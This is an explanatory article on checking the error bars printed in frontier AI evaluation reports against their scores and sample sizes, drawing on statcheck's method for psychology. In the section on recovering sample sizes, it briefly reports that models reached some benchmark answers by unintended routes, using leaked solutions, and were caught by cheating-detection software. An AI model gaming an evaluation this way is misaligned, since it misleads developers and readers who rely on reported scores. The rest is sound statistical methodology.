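# Recomputing error bars in frontier AI evaluation reports from their sample sizes

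## Error bars, statcheck and the idea of recomputing them

When an AI developer releases a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), it usually publishes a report, often called a system card or model card, of how the model did on tests of mathematics, programming, scientific knowledge or dangerous capabilities. Independent evaluators write similar reports. Some scores in these reports have an error bar, a range around the number that indicates how far chance alone could have moved it. For the simplest kind of test, an outsider without access to the developer's data can recalculate the error bar from the score and the number of questions, then compare it with the printed one. Psychology has had a similar check since 2015, when a free program called statcheck began recomputing the p-values in published papers from the other numbers printed beside them.

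### Scores, standard errors and what a bar describes

A test of this kind consists of items, each a question or task that the model passes or fails. An attempt is one run of the model on one item. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two attempts at the same item can have different results, and some developers run several attempts per item and average them. By convention, n is the number of items and K is the number of attempts per item. The score is the share of attempts that succeed.

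Suppose a model attempts each of 100 items once and passes 60. Its score is 60%, but a different set of 100 similar items, or a second run, might have produced 57% or 64%. The standard error (SE) is the standard deviation that the score would show over many such repetitions. For a score p on n independent pass-or-fail items, statisticians estimate it as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

which in the example is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 9.6 points, the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. The "95%" describes the method: over many repetitions, intervals built this way capture the true value about 95 times in 100. (The figure 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which describes averages over many items well and averages over a few items less well.)

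Readers need these bars mostly to compare models. If a second model passes 65 of another 100 items of the same kind, its standard error is 4.8 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(4.9² + 4.8²), about 6.8 points. A five-point lead could then easily be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide written at the AI developer Anthropic, gives this formula and notes that an analyst can apply it to two reports published independently. An item-by-item comparison is more precise, but it requires both models' results on every item. Readers who have only the printed bars must rely on them, and a wrong bar in one report distorts every comparison that uses it.

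The "true value" that a bar describes, though, can be either how well the model does on these exact 100 items or its ability on all items of the kind, of which these 100 are a sample. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST. Miller works with the second. He assumes that the questions are a random sample from an infinite, unseen population, and that the test exists to measure the skill behind all the questions in that population.

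If the model in the example always passes the same 60 items and always fails the other 40, every rerun scores 60%. The error bar for benchmark accuracy, meaning its performance on those 100 items, then has zero width. The error bar for how the model would do on fresh items still has a half-width of 9.6 points. If the model instead has an independent 60% chance of passing each item, and makes one attempt per item, both error bars have a half-width of 9.6 points, because all the variation comes from the attempts and none from which items the test contains. Real models fall somewhere between these cases.

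NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, compares intervals for a selection of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on these questions without differing significantly in the ability that the questions sample. Either kind of error bar is legitimate if the reader knows which one is shown, but printed error bars often aren't labelled.

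### How statcheck works and what it found

Most conclusions in psychology rest on p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result "significant" when that probability is below .05. Michèle Nuijten, a researcher at Tilburg University who helped to develop statcheck, gives a typical example in an article for the LSE Impact Blog: "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05". The 1.91 is the test statistic, which measures the difference between two groups against the noise in the data. The 58 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size (two groups totalling 60 people give 58). These two numbers determine the p-value, which anyone can look up in a statistical table. Here it is .06, so the reported numbers don't support the claim of significance.

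Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe how statcheck checks p-values at scale. It converts an article to plain text and searches for results in the format that the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes: a test statistic, its degrees of freedom in brackets, and a p-value. It then recomputes the p-value from the statistic and the degrees of freedom, and marks any disagreement with the reported p-value as an inconsistency. If the two p-values also fall on opposite sides of .05, it marks a gross inconsistency, which later versions call a decision inconsistency.

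The program makes two allowances to keep the comparison fair. The more important one is for rounding. A paper might print t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. A t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, but the printed 2.0 may be rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, which gives p-values from .0498 to .0613. Because the bottom of that range is below .05, the program accepts the result. The other allowance is for one-tailed tests, in which the researcher predicts the direction of an effect in advance and so halves the p-value. If "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears anywhere in the article, and the result would be correct as a one-tailed test, the program counts it as consistent.

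Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals and found usable test results in 16,695 of them, with 258,105 p-values in all. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistency and 12.9% contained a gross one. The rates per p-value were lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%, because an article with usable results typically had eleven of them.

*What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, part of the program's manual, warns that an inconsistency may come from an error in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom just as easily as from one in the p-value. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of a misplaced decimal point. Someone who types F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03 produces a gross inconsistency even though the p-value is correct. They think most inconsistencies are accidents, since nobody gains by turning .38 into .37. However, gross inconsistencies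 were more common among p-values presented as significant (1.56%) than among those presented as nonsignificant (0.97%). The data cannot distinguish between three possible explanations for this difference: deliberate rounding, less careful checking of welcome results, and a tendency of journals to accept papers whose accidental errors favoured a positive finding.

There is some evidence that using statcheck changes what gets published. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares more than 7,000 articles from two journals that introduced the program into peer review and two matched journals that did not. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used it. The journals chose whether to adopt the program, so this evidence is only suggestive.

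### Accuracy, and the problem of corrected statistics

The program generally cannot use results in tables, and it misses results that depart even slightly from APA style, such as those with a semicolon where a comma should be. In their first validity check, Nuijten and colleagues found that it extracted 67.5% of the results that human coders had found. The FAQ page of the statcheck website now lists that share as about 60%, and the accuracy for extracted results as 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings.

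Schmidt (2017), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, raised an objection that is more about the logic of the check than about how statcheck extracts results from papers. Some statistical tests need a correction. An analysis of repeated measurements on the same people, for instance, makes an assumption about how those measurements vary together. When the data violate it, the standard remedy multiplies the degrees of freedom by a factor between zero and one, which raises the p-value. Many psychologists then report the corrected p-value with the original degrees of freedom, because fractional degrees of freedom confuse readers. Statcheck recomputes from the original degrees of freedom, gets a smaller p-value, and flags the paper. For one of Schmidt's own results, reported as F(3, 21) = 6.47, p = .017, statcheck computed a p-value of .003.

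A paper that needed the correction but left it out passes the check, because its three numbers agree. For tests of this sort, then, a mismatch can appear because a paper applied the correction properly.

In one of Schmidt's own papers, statcheck flagged 18 results, of which 4 were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms; in another, 1 was real and 16 were false. Two papers by an author who routinely corrects p-values are not a representative sample of psychology. Statcheck's developers had already acknowledged that the program cannot handle corrected p-values, but they thought such corrections were too rare to matter. Only 0.3% of the articles in their sample contained the word "Bonferroni", the best-known correction for running many tests at once. Schmidt found the word in 7.6% of the roughly 800 papers on his computer.

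Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues replied with a second validity study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies (2017)*. They conceded that corrections are more common than they had first estimated, and they found numerous inconsistencies among results corrected in the way Schmidt described. They also showed that these inconsistencies do not account for the high overall rate of errors in psychology. The two sides never agreed on the accuracy of single flags, although they used the same data. The developers reported that statcheck detects between 85.3% and 100% of true inconsistencies. Schmidt reported that it detects 51.8%, and that only 60.4% of its flags are correct.

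The counts explain most of the gap. The sample held 1,120 tests, of which the program failed to recognise 435. Among the rest, according to Schmidt and to a comment under Nuijten's blog article that draws on his calculations, it correctly flagged 29 inconsistent results, missed 5, wrongly flagged 19 and correctly passed 632. It therefore caught 29 of the 34 inconsistent results among the tests it recognised, or 85.3% (a calculation made for this reference), which is the lower end of the developers' range. Schmidt's lower figure also counts as missed about 22 inconsistent results that he estimates were among the unrecognised tests. His 60.4% is the share of flags that were correct, 29 of 48. Overall accuracy can still be high because nearly all tests are consistent, and a program that passed every test would be right about 95% of the time. The developers' numbers are reassuring enough for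 a reader who wants to know how common errors are in a field, but Schmidt's 60% is more relevant to an author whose paper has been flagged, and it means that someone has to check the flag against the paper.

To get around the difficulty, Nuijten and Polanin (2020) later proposed in *statcheck* that authors report the fully corrected result, including the degrees of freedom, so that the numbers agree again. They also proposed that authors correct for multiple tests by lowering the significance threshold instead of adjusting the p-value. This leaves the work to authors, and it helps only in a field that can get them to follow a format.

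### From p-values to the bars in AI reports

The core of the method carries over. A score, a number of items and an error bar must be consistent with one another, much as a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value must be. Suppose a report gives the earlier score of 60% on 100 items with a 95% error bar of plus or minus 3 points. With one attempt per item, a bar that narrow would require about 1,024 items. The allowance for rounding also carries over. The "3" could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5, but even 3.5 would require about 750 items, so the simple calculation did not produce that bar.

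It need not have been a mistake. If the developer made ten independent attempts at each of the 100 items, and all the items were equally hard for the model, the correct half-width would be 3.0 points. If the items differed in difficulty, an error bar for benchmark accuracy would be even narrower. Statcheck recomputes a single p-value, or two counting the one-tailed version, but a given score, number of items and number of attempts are compatible with a range of standard errors. An AI report can also contain several different kinds of error bar, all legitimate, so a checker has to find out which one the developer meant before calling anything inconsistent.

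Schmidt's objection applies fully here. Test items often come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, and a developer who allows for this will report a wider error bar than the simple formula gives. A check based on that formula would flag this developer and pass another who ignored the grouping.

The lack of a common format is the bigger practical obstacle. Statcheck works because psychologists write their results in one prescribed way. Its co-developer wrote in a Retraction Watch guest post, *Making error detection easier* (2015), that the only thing another field would absolutely need for an adapted version is a very specific reporting standard. AI evaluation has no such standard, only advice. Miller recommends printing the number of questions in each test and, in brackets beneath each score, its standard error. The author checklist in *Learning the Error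 Patterns of Language Models* (2026) requires authors to state what source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. A developer that followed either piece of advice would make its bars far easier to check. But *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, describes the adoption of such methods as uneven and finds no cohesive statistical framework behind them. For now, a person has to read each report and look for the item count, which may be in a footnote or a different document.

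Machine learning does have a close relative of statcheck, for scores. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) covers programs that sort cases into two classes, such as diseased and healthy. Given the number of cases in each class, only certain combinations of scores are arithmetically possible. The accompanying software searches for any set of right and wrong answers that could have produced the published scores, allowing for rounding, so a printed 0.945 may be anything from 0.9445 to 0.9455. If no such set exists, either the scores or the assumed description of the test must be wrong. An earlier version of the method, applied to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images, led to the conclusion that most of them ranked algorithms by figures that were not directly comparable, even though they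 used the same test images. This check produces no statistical false alarms because it doesn't estimate chance variation. Error bars are estimates of chance variation, so a check on them cannot be as strict.

A limited search found no published work that systematically recomputes the error bars in AI developers' reports. The closest is Miller's criticism of the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which he also singles out as a rare case of a developer giving confidence intervals. He faults it for using the binomial formula throughout. The formula tends to give bars that are too wide on tests that award partial credit, where answers can score between 0 and 1, and probably gives bars that are too narrow on reading-comprehension tests, where many questions share a passage. A program modelled on statcheck would have passed every bar Miller criticised, because recomputing them with the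 binomial formula gives the same result.

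## Recovering the score, the sample size and the meaning of the bar

To recompute an error bar, a checker needs the score, the number of items n, the number of attempts per item K, the bar's half-width and its confidence level. The checker also needs to know whether the developer treated the items, the attempts or both as random when calculating the bar. Developers rarely print all of this in one place, and they leave some of it out. A checker can sometimes recover a missing n or K from the scores, because a model can only pass a whole number of attempts.

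### Where developers print the inputs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 shows how scattered the inputs can be. For GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the text gives both n (198) and K (5). For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Anthropic ran its own model 15 times on each task. The chart's caption gives 890 trials for one rival model and 445 for each of two others, or ten and five per task, so bars in the same chart can have different values of K. CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, contains 2,323 charts, but Anthropic used 1,000 questions, so n is 1,000. For WebArena, a test of using websites, the card gives five runs but no task count, so a checker has to look up the count in the benchmark's documentation.

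Even then, knowing the benchmark isn't enough to know n, because an evaluation may use only some of its questions. BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure facts on the web, has 1,266 questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) introduces a subset of 120 that is cheaper to run, with 60 for developing a system and 60 for validating it. At the same score, an error bar based on 60 questions is 4.6 times as wide as one based on 1,266.

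K can be harder to determine than n. In its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reports that the model, "given 12 attempts at each task", completed 46.0% of a set of high-school hacking challenges. That figure could be the share of challenges solved at least once in 12 attempts or the average success rate over the 12, and the two have different error bars. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, OpenAI gave each model five tries per problem and averaged only those that produced a usable answer. K therefore varied from problem to problem, and outsiders can't tell how.

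Some results can't be checked with the binomial formula from the previous section because the score isn't a share of passes. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card, for example, includes chess-style ratings, the final bank balance of a simulated vending-machine business, and scores from tests that award partial credit.

### Recovering n from a correction

In March 2026 Anthropic lowered two BrowseComp scores for Opus 4.6, after better cheating-detection software flagged answers the model had reached by unintended routes. The changelog at the front of the card gives enough detail to recover the sample size. For a single copy of the model, Anthropic marked three more answers wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a version in which one copy delegates work to others, the software flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked solutions and reran those questions, and the model still got 8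 right, a net loss of three that lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Three answers were therefore worth about 0.24 percentage points. Because of rounding, the real drop could be anything from 0.23 to 0.25 points, so there were between 1,200 and 1,304 scored attempts. In that range, only 1,266 reproduces all four percentages. The model passed 1,063 and then 1,060 attempts in the first case, and 1,099 and then 1,096 in the second. (These and the other counts and fits in this section are calculations made for this reference.) Anthropic gives the number of questions as 1,266 elsewhere in the card, and *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* gives the same number.

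The calculation recovers only the total number of attempts, n times K, so the result would also fit 633 questions with two attempts each. The benchmark's published size rules that out and leaves one attempt per question.

This matters because a note under the card's main results table says that Opus 4.6 results are averages over five trials unless otherwise noted. BrowseComp isn't in that table, but a checker might reasonably apply the note to it. Five attempts per question would make 6,330 attempts, and three wrong answers would then have lowered the score by only 0.05 points. The scores alone would not reveal the mistake, since 83.97% fits 6,330 attempts as well as it fits 1,266. A checker who assumed five attempts could expect an error bar up to 2.2 times narrower than the real data support.

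A second card lets us test the same n. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, the single-copy score fell from 74.72% to 74.01% after Anthropic marked nine answers wrong. Those percentages match 946 and 937 of 1,266. The other correction is off by one answer. The software flagged 11 answers and the model kept 5 of them, a loss of six, which should have lowered the score from 82.62% to 82.15%. Anthropic printed 82.07%, which matches a loss of seven. Perhaps the model kept only four, or Anthropic made another correction it didn't mention. As with statcheck, the mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong, but it makes no practical difference to n or the error bar.

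Corrections like these are informative only if the developer reports enough decimals. Anthropic also corrected Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three more cases of cheating. Because these scores are rounded to one decimal, the real drop could have been anything up to 0.2 points, so we can infer only that there were more than 1,500 attempts.

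The same limit applies to single scores. A percentage printed to two decimals has roughly an n/10,000 chance of fitting an unrelated sample of n attempts by luck. For 1,266 attempts this is about 13%, so one matching score would have been weak evidence of the sample size. Above 10,000 attempts every such percentage fits, so Anthropic's 80.84% on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with the stated 12,500 attempts (500 problems, 25 times each) but doesn't confirm them. The score does rule out a single run of the 500 problems, which could only give multiples of 0.2%.

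### A benchmark with two hidden items

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The current version has 43 problems. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its newest model, gives Tier 4 scores for five models but not the number of problems each score covers. With 43 problems, possible scores are more than two percentage points apart, which makes a wrong sample size easy to spot.

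| Model | Printed score | Nearest score on 41 problems | Nearest score on 43 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40/41 = 97.6% | 42/43 = 97.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36/41 = 87.8% | 38/43 = 88.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36/41 = 87.8% | 38/43 = 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34/41 = 82.9% | 36/43 = 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30/41 = 73.2% | 31/43 = 72.1% |

None of the five scores fits 43 problems with one attempt each, but four fit 41. 41 is the only number below 82 that fits 97.6%, 87.8% and 73.2% together. A printed score would match 41 by chance only about 4% of the time, so matches from three different scores are strong evidence for 41.

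Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains the missing two problems. Two of the 43 are public, and the scores on Epoch's website cover only the private ones unless it states otherwise. That rule is for Epoch's website, but judging by the arithmetic, the figures in OpenAI's table seem to follow it too.

Epoch did the same with the first version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 2 public problems and 48 private ones. *FrontierMath Tier 4* compares several models and gives counts beside the percentages. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved six problems (13%) in one run and eight (17%) in at least one of two runs. Those percentages fit 48 problems, since out of 50 they would have been 12% and 16%. Epoch later removed seven problems, so the sample size under the same benchmark name has dropped from 48 to 41.

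The inference would be weaker if the score were an average over several attempts at each problem. A model that attempted all 43 problems K times could score any multiple of 1/(43K), and the smallest K for which one of those multiples rounds to 97.6% is 19. Nineteen attempts at each of 43 very expensive problems is possible but seems much less likely than one attempt at each of 41.

The 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol remains unexplained. A set of 41 problems could produce that score only if the model attempted each one at least 20 times. Someone may have rounded 82.9% to 83% and later added back a decimal place, but we can't tell from the table. OpenAI notes that each score is the model's highest across its effort settings (how long it is allowed to think). Choosing the best setting raises other problems, but it doesn't change which fractions are possible.

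A sample size of 41 instead of 43 changes the width of an error bar by only about 2%. A bigger problem is that the usual formula works badly for a score of 40 out of 41. OpenAI also rounds this score to 98% in the text of the announcement, which fits both 40 of 41 and 42 of 43.

### When K doesn't match its label

Scores can also contradict a stated number of attempts. For the o1 system card of December 2024, OpenAI tested whether models could carry out small laboratory-related jobs on a computer. One job was to find the published genetic sequence of the Ebola virus and report its beginning. The results table is headed "Success Rate over 10 Rollouts", where a rollout is one attempt. Ten attempts at one task can only give multiples of 10%, and most scores in the table are multiples of 10%. But in the Ebola column, one version of o1 scored 17% and two others scored 83%.

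Those figures, 17% and 83%, fit one and five successes in six attempts. Perhaps OpenAI ran six attempts for these models, or ran ten and had to discard four. The heading could still be right if OpenAI averaged over several versions of the task. Three versions with ten attempts each would make 30 attempts, and 5 and 25 successes out of 30 also round to 17% and 83%. OpenAI describes only one Ebola prompt, as an example, so there could have been others.

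The difference matters for the error bar. For a success rate of five in six, the standard error is 15 percentage points with six attempts and 12 with ten, though the formula is crude for samples this small. Because all the attempts were at one task, even a correct bar would describe the model's reliability only on that task, not on other laboratory jobs.

The column headings also mislabel the figures as "pass@10", when they are ordinary success rates, also known as pass@1. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Ten attempts at one task give only one yes-or-no observation of pass@10, so an estimate of it from this data could only be 0% or 100%.

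Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card reports a GPQA Diamond score of 91.31% and states that the 198 questions were run five times. The score is consistent with five runs, since 904 correct answers in 990 attempts gives 91.31%. No whole number of correct answers gives that percentage with fewer than five runs.

For AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students, Anthropic reports 99.79%, again as an average over five trials. Assuming the usual 30 problems, five trials make 150 attempts and can't produce that score, because one failure would give 99.33% and no failures would give 100%. The smallest number of trials that fits is 16, with 479 of 480 attempts correct. "Five trials" may be standard wording that nobody updated, but we can't tell from the score alone.

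### Measuring a bar on a chart

Once a checker has the score, n and K, they need the half-width, which developers often show only as a line on a chart. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic draws error bars for CharXiv and two other tests of image understanding but states only the scores in the text, not the widths, so the checker has to measure the bars on the chart.

A reader can find the chart's scale by counting the pixels between two labelled marks on the axis and working out how many percentage points one pixel represents. Measuring the error bar from bottom to top, converting that length to points and halving it gives the bar's half-width. The bar's midpoint should match the printed score. If it doesn't, either the measurement is off or the bar is asymmetric, as some kinds of interval are.

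The reading error depends mostly on the scale of the chart. Suppose a chart shows Opus 4.6's score on CharXiv with an image-cropping tool, 77.4% on 1,000 questions, and its axis from 0 to 100% is 500 pixels tall. (The score and sample size are real, but the chart is invented.) One pixel is then 0.2 points, so an error bar that measures 26 pixels is 5.2 points long and has a half-width of 2.6 points. If the reader could be wrong by one pixel at each end, the true length is between 24 and 28 pixels, and the half-width is between 2.4 and 2.8 points.

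To see what this means for a check, the checker can turn the binomial formula around and ask what sample size would give such a bar. For a 95% interval the implied sample size is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

where h is the half-width as a proportion. A half-width of 2.6 points implies 994 items, close to the true 1,000. But the reading error allows anything from 857 to 1,167, because squaring h roughly doubles its relative error. As with rounding, a bar is inconsistent only if no value in this range works. Zooming in helps if the developer published the chart as vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size. So does an axis that covers only part of the scale, since each pixel then represents fewer points.

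### What an unlabelled bar might mean

The formula above assumes the bar is a 95% confidence interval. If the bar instead showed one standard error on either side of the score, its half-width of 2.6 points would imply only 259 items. Many charts don't show which convention the developer used.

Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, found in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) that when AI developers plot error bars at all, the bars almost always show one standard error on either side, and most have no clear label. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, prints a mean plus or minus a number that it doesn't explain beyond labeling it a "range" on its full leaderboard. Epoch AI labels the bars in its interactive charts as standard errors, but only in two views of the data.

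Anthropic labelled some results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing from the observed data many times and recording how much the score varies. A developer can then plot either a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the redrawn scores, or a 95% confidence interval, which is the range that contains the middle 95% of them and is nearly twice as wide on each side. Arawjo points out that readers can't tell from the label which one Anthropic plotted, or at what confidence level. The words "within problems" suggest that Anthropic redrew attempts and kept the set of problems fixed, which can narrow a bar by much more than the choice of confidence level.

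Arawjo had come across only one report that used 95% confidence intervals as its error bars, from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. His survey was informal and missed at least one other case. In its February 2026 Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic captioned the three image-understanding charts "Shown with 95% CI". The captions give the confidence level, but not whether Anthropic included the variation from which items were in the test. Newer reports are not necessarily better. The results tables in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra have no error bars.

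For large samples, converting between conventions takes one multiplication. The last column applies each factor to the example from the previous section, a score of 60% on 100 items.

| What the bar shows | Half-width in standard errors | Half-width for 60% on 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error (about 68%) | 1 | 4.9 points |
| 90% confidence interval | 1.645 | 8.1 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.96 | 9.6 points |
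| 99% confidence interval | 2.576 | 12.6 points |

A reader can convert a bar from one convention to another by dividing its half-width by the old convention's factor and multiplying by the new one's. For example, a half-width of 8.1 points at 90% becomes 9.6 points at 95%. Arawjo warns that these factors are unreliable for samples below about 30 or for data far from a bell curve.

The mistake grows when the checker works back to a sample size, because that calculation squares the factor. Reading the one-standard-error bar in the table as a 95% interval gives a sample size of 384 items instead of 100. Reading a 90% interval as a 95% one inflates the implied sample size by 42%.

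Ordinary readers can also misread error bars. Arawjo argues that when people see two bars that don't overlap, they treat the difference as nearly certain. If the bars are 95% intervals of equal width that just touch, that reading is about right, since the difference has a p-value of about .006. If the same bars show one standard error each, the p-value is about .16 (calculated for this reference, assuming independent scores), which most researchers would not consider evidence of a difference.

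When there is no label, the checker may be able to infer the convention from the widths. The checker calculates a 95% half-width for each score and divides the printed half-width by it to get the width ratio. Ratios of about 0.51 throughout a report suggest that the developer plotted one standard error, while 0.84 suggests a 90% interval and 1.31 a 99% interval. However, averaging four independent attempts at equally difficult items also halves the error bar, and the resulting ratio of 0.50 is too close to 0.51 to distinguish on a chart. Tests that the developer ran only once per item are the best ones to check, because repeated attempts cannot have narrowed their bars.

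## The binomial calculation and the range of widths it permits

When a model attempts each item once, the items are independent, and each attempt passes or fails, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. The printed half-width should then match the recomputed one, giving a width ratio of 1. If the model made several attempts per item or the test awards partial credit, the formula gives limits on the width instead of a single value.

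Suppose a report gives a score of 70% on 500 items with a 95% error bar of plus or minus 2.8 points. The formula gives a half-width of 4.0 points, so the width ratio is 0.70. The implied sample size is 1,029 items. Both figures express the same mismatch, because the implied sample size is always the stated one divided by the square of the width ratio. The ratio is better for spotting a pattern across many scores. The implied sample size is better for guessing at a cause, since 1,029 might turn out to be the size of another version of the test. (Calculations in this section without a named source are ones made for this reference.)

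Many developers bootstrap their error bars instead of using the formula, though Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average over many items. The check still works in these cases because a bootstrap that resamples single-attempt items gives nearly the same width as the formula.

### Allowing for rounding

A half-width printed as "±2" could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 points. Because the implied sample size depends on the square of the half-width, this leaves a very wide range of possible sample sizes. For a score of 50%, each extra decimal place narrows the range considerably:

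| Printed half-width | Possible half-widths | Implied number of items |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1,537 to 4,268 |
| ±2.0 | 1.95 to 2.05 | 2,286 to 2,525 |
| ±2.00 | 1.995 to 2.005 | 2,390 to 2,413 |

A bar printed as ±2 is too coarse for most purposes. With 2,401 items and a score of 50%, the correct 95% half-width is 2.00 points. A 90% interval would have a half-width of 1.68, which also rounds to 2, and so would a bar that was 20% too wide. A checker could still detect a bar that showed only one standard error, because its half-width of 1.02 would round to 1. To detect smaller errors, the checker needs at least one decimal place.

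Rounding the score matters much less, except near 0% or 100%. A score printed as 50% could be anywhere from 49.5% to 50.5%, but the half-width hardly changes over that range. On 1,000 items, a score printed as 2% could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, which gives half-widths from 0.75 to 0.97 points.

The fair procedure is to allow for rounding, as statcheck does for p-values. The checker computes the smallest and largest half-widths that the rounded score allows, finds the range of values that would round to the printed half-width, and reports a mismatch only if the two ranges don't overlap.

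### Identifying an unlabelled plus-or-minus

Scale AI's leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam gives a score and an unexplained plus-or-minus figure for each model. The test has 2,500 questions, according to both the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the test's creators, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium.

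For a score of 25% on 2,500 questions, one standard error is 0.87 points. The half-width is 1.42 points for a 90% interval, 1.70 for a 95% interval and 2.23 for a 99% interval. The leaderboard shows one model at 25.20 ± 1.70 and another at 25.32 ± 1.70, so the ± figure is the half-width of a 95% interval. Scale Labs also ranks models by comparing 95% intervals, and Scale AI labels the same kind of figure "95% Confidence" on some of its other leaderboards.

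The leaderboard has 55 rows, and the formula reproduces the printed half-width in 50 of them to two decimals. Two more are off by 0.01. The other three are too wide for 2,500 questions:

| Printed result | Half-width for 2,500 questions | Implied number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 46.50 ± 2.00 | 1.96 | about 2,390 |
| 30.12 ± 1.83 | 1.80 | about 2,410 |
| 24.37 ± 1.81 | 1.68 | about 2,160 |

The scores support this reading. With one attempt at each of 2,500 questions, a score can only be a multiple of 0.04%, and 53 of the 55 scores are. The two exceptions, 46.50% and 24.37%, are both in the table above. For at least these two models, then, the leaderboard seems to show results on a different number of questions.

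Scale Labs may have tested the model in the third row only on text. About 14% of the questions require a diagram or figure, which leaves roughly 2,150 that a model could attempt from the text alone, close to the implied 2,160. In the other two rows, perhaps some requests failed and were left out of the total. These differences would matter little to a reader, since the largest makes the bar only 8% wider.

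An older copy of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, last updated in August 2025, contains a plainer mistake. It lists one model's score as 7.24 ± 76.00, but the formula gives ±1.02. The model's calibration error, which measures how badly its stated confidence matches its accuracy, is also listed as 76 beside the score, so the ±76.00 is probably a copying mistake.

The mistake doesn't seem to have affected the ranking. Scale AI ranks each model by counting how many others have intervals entirely above its own, then adding one. An interval reaching 83% would have put this model joint first. Scale AI ranked it 13th, the rank it would get with an interval of ±1.02.

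### The range for repeated attempts

If the model attempts each item several times, each item's result is an average, such as 0.75 for three passes in four. The width of the error bar then also depends on how much the items vary in difficulty for that model. Developers rarely publish that variation, but a checker can still work out the narrowest and widest error bars possible.

Let x be the true pass rate for an item, meaning the share of attempts that the model would pass in the long run, and let p be the average of x over all items of the kind. Miller splits the variance of an item's result into two parts:

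variance = Var(x) + (average of x(1 − x))/K

The first part comes from which items happen to be in the test. The second comes from luck in the attempts, and averaging over K independent attempts divides it by K. Since the average of x² is p² + Var(x), the average of x(1 − x) is p(1 − p) − Var(x). Substituting that into the first equation gives

variance = p(1 − p)/K + (1 − 1/K) × Var(x)

The only unknown is Var(x), the variation in difficulty. It is zero if all the items are equally hard for the model. It can't be more than p(1 − p), which it reaches if the model always passes some items and always fails the rest. Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root therefore puts the true standard error between

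√(p(1 − p)/(nK)) and √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 50% on 100 items with four attempts each, the standard error must be between 2.5 and 5 points, so the 95% half-width must be between 4.9 and 9.8 points.

Real error bars should usually fall well inside the range. Miller works through a case in which the pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Var(x) is 1/12. The table applies this case to a test of 100 items with an average score of 50%.

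| Attempts per item | Narrowest 95% half-width | Half-width with evenly spread difficulty | Widest 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 9.8 |

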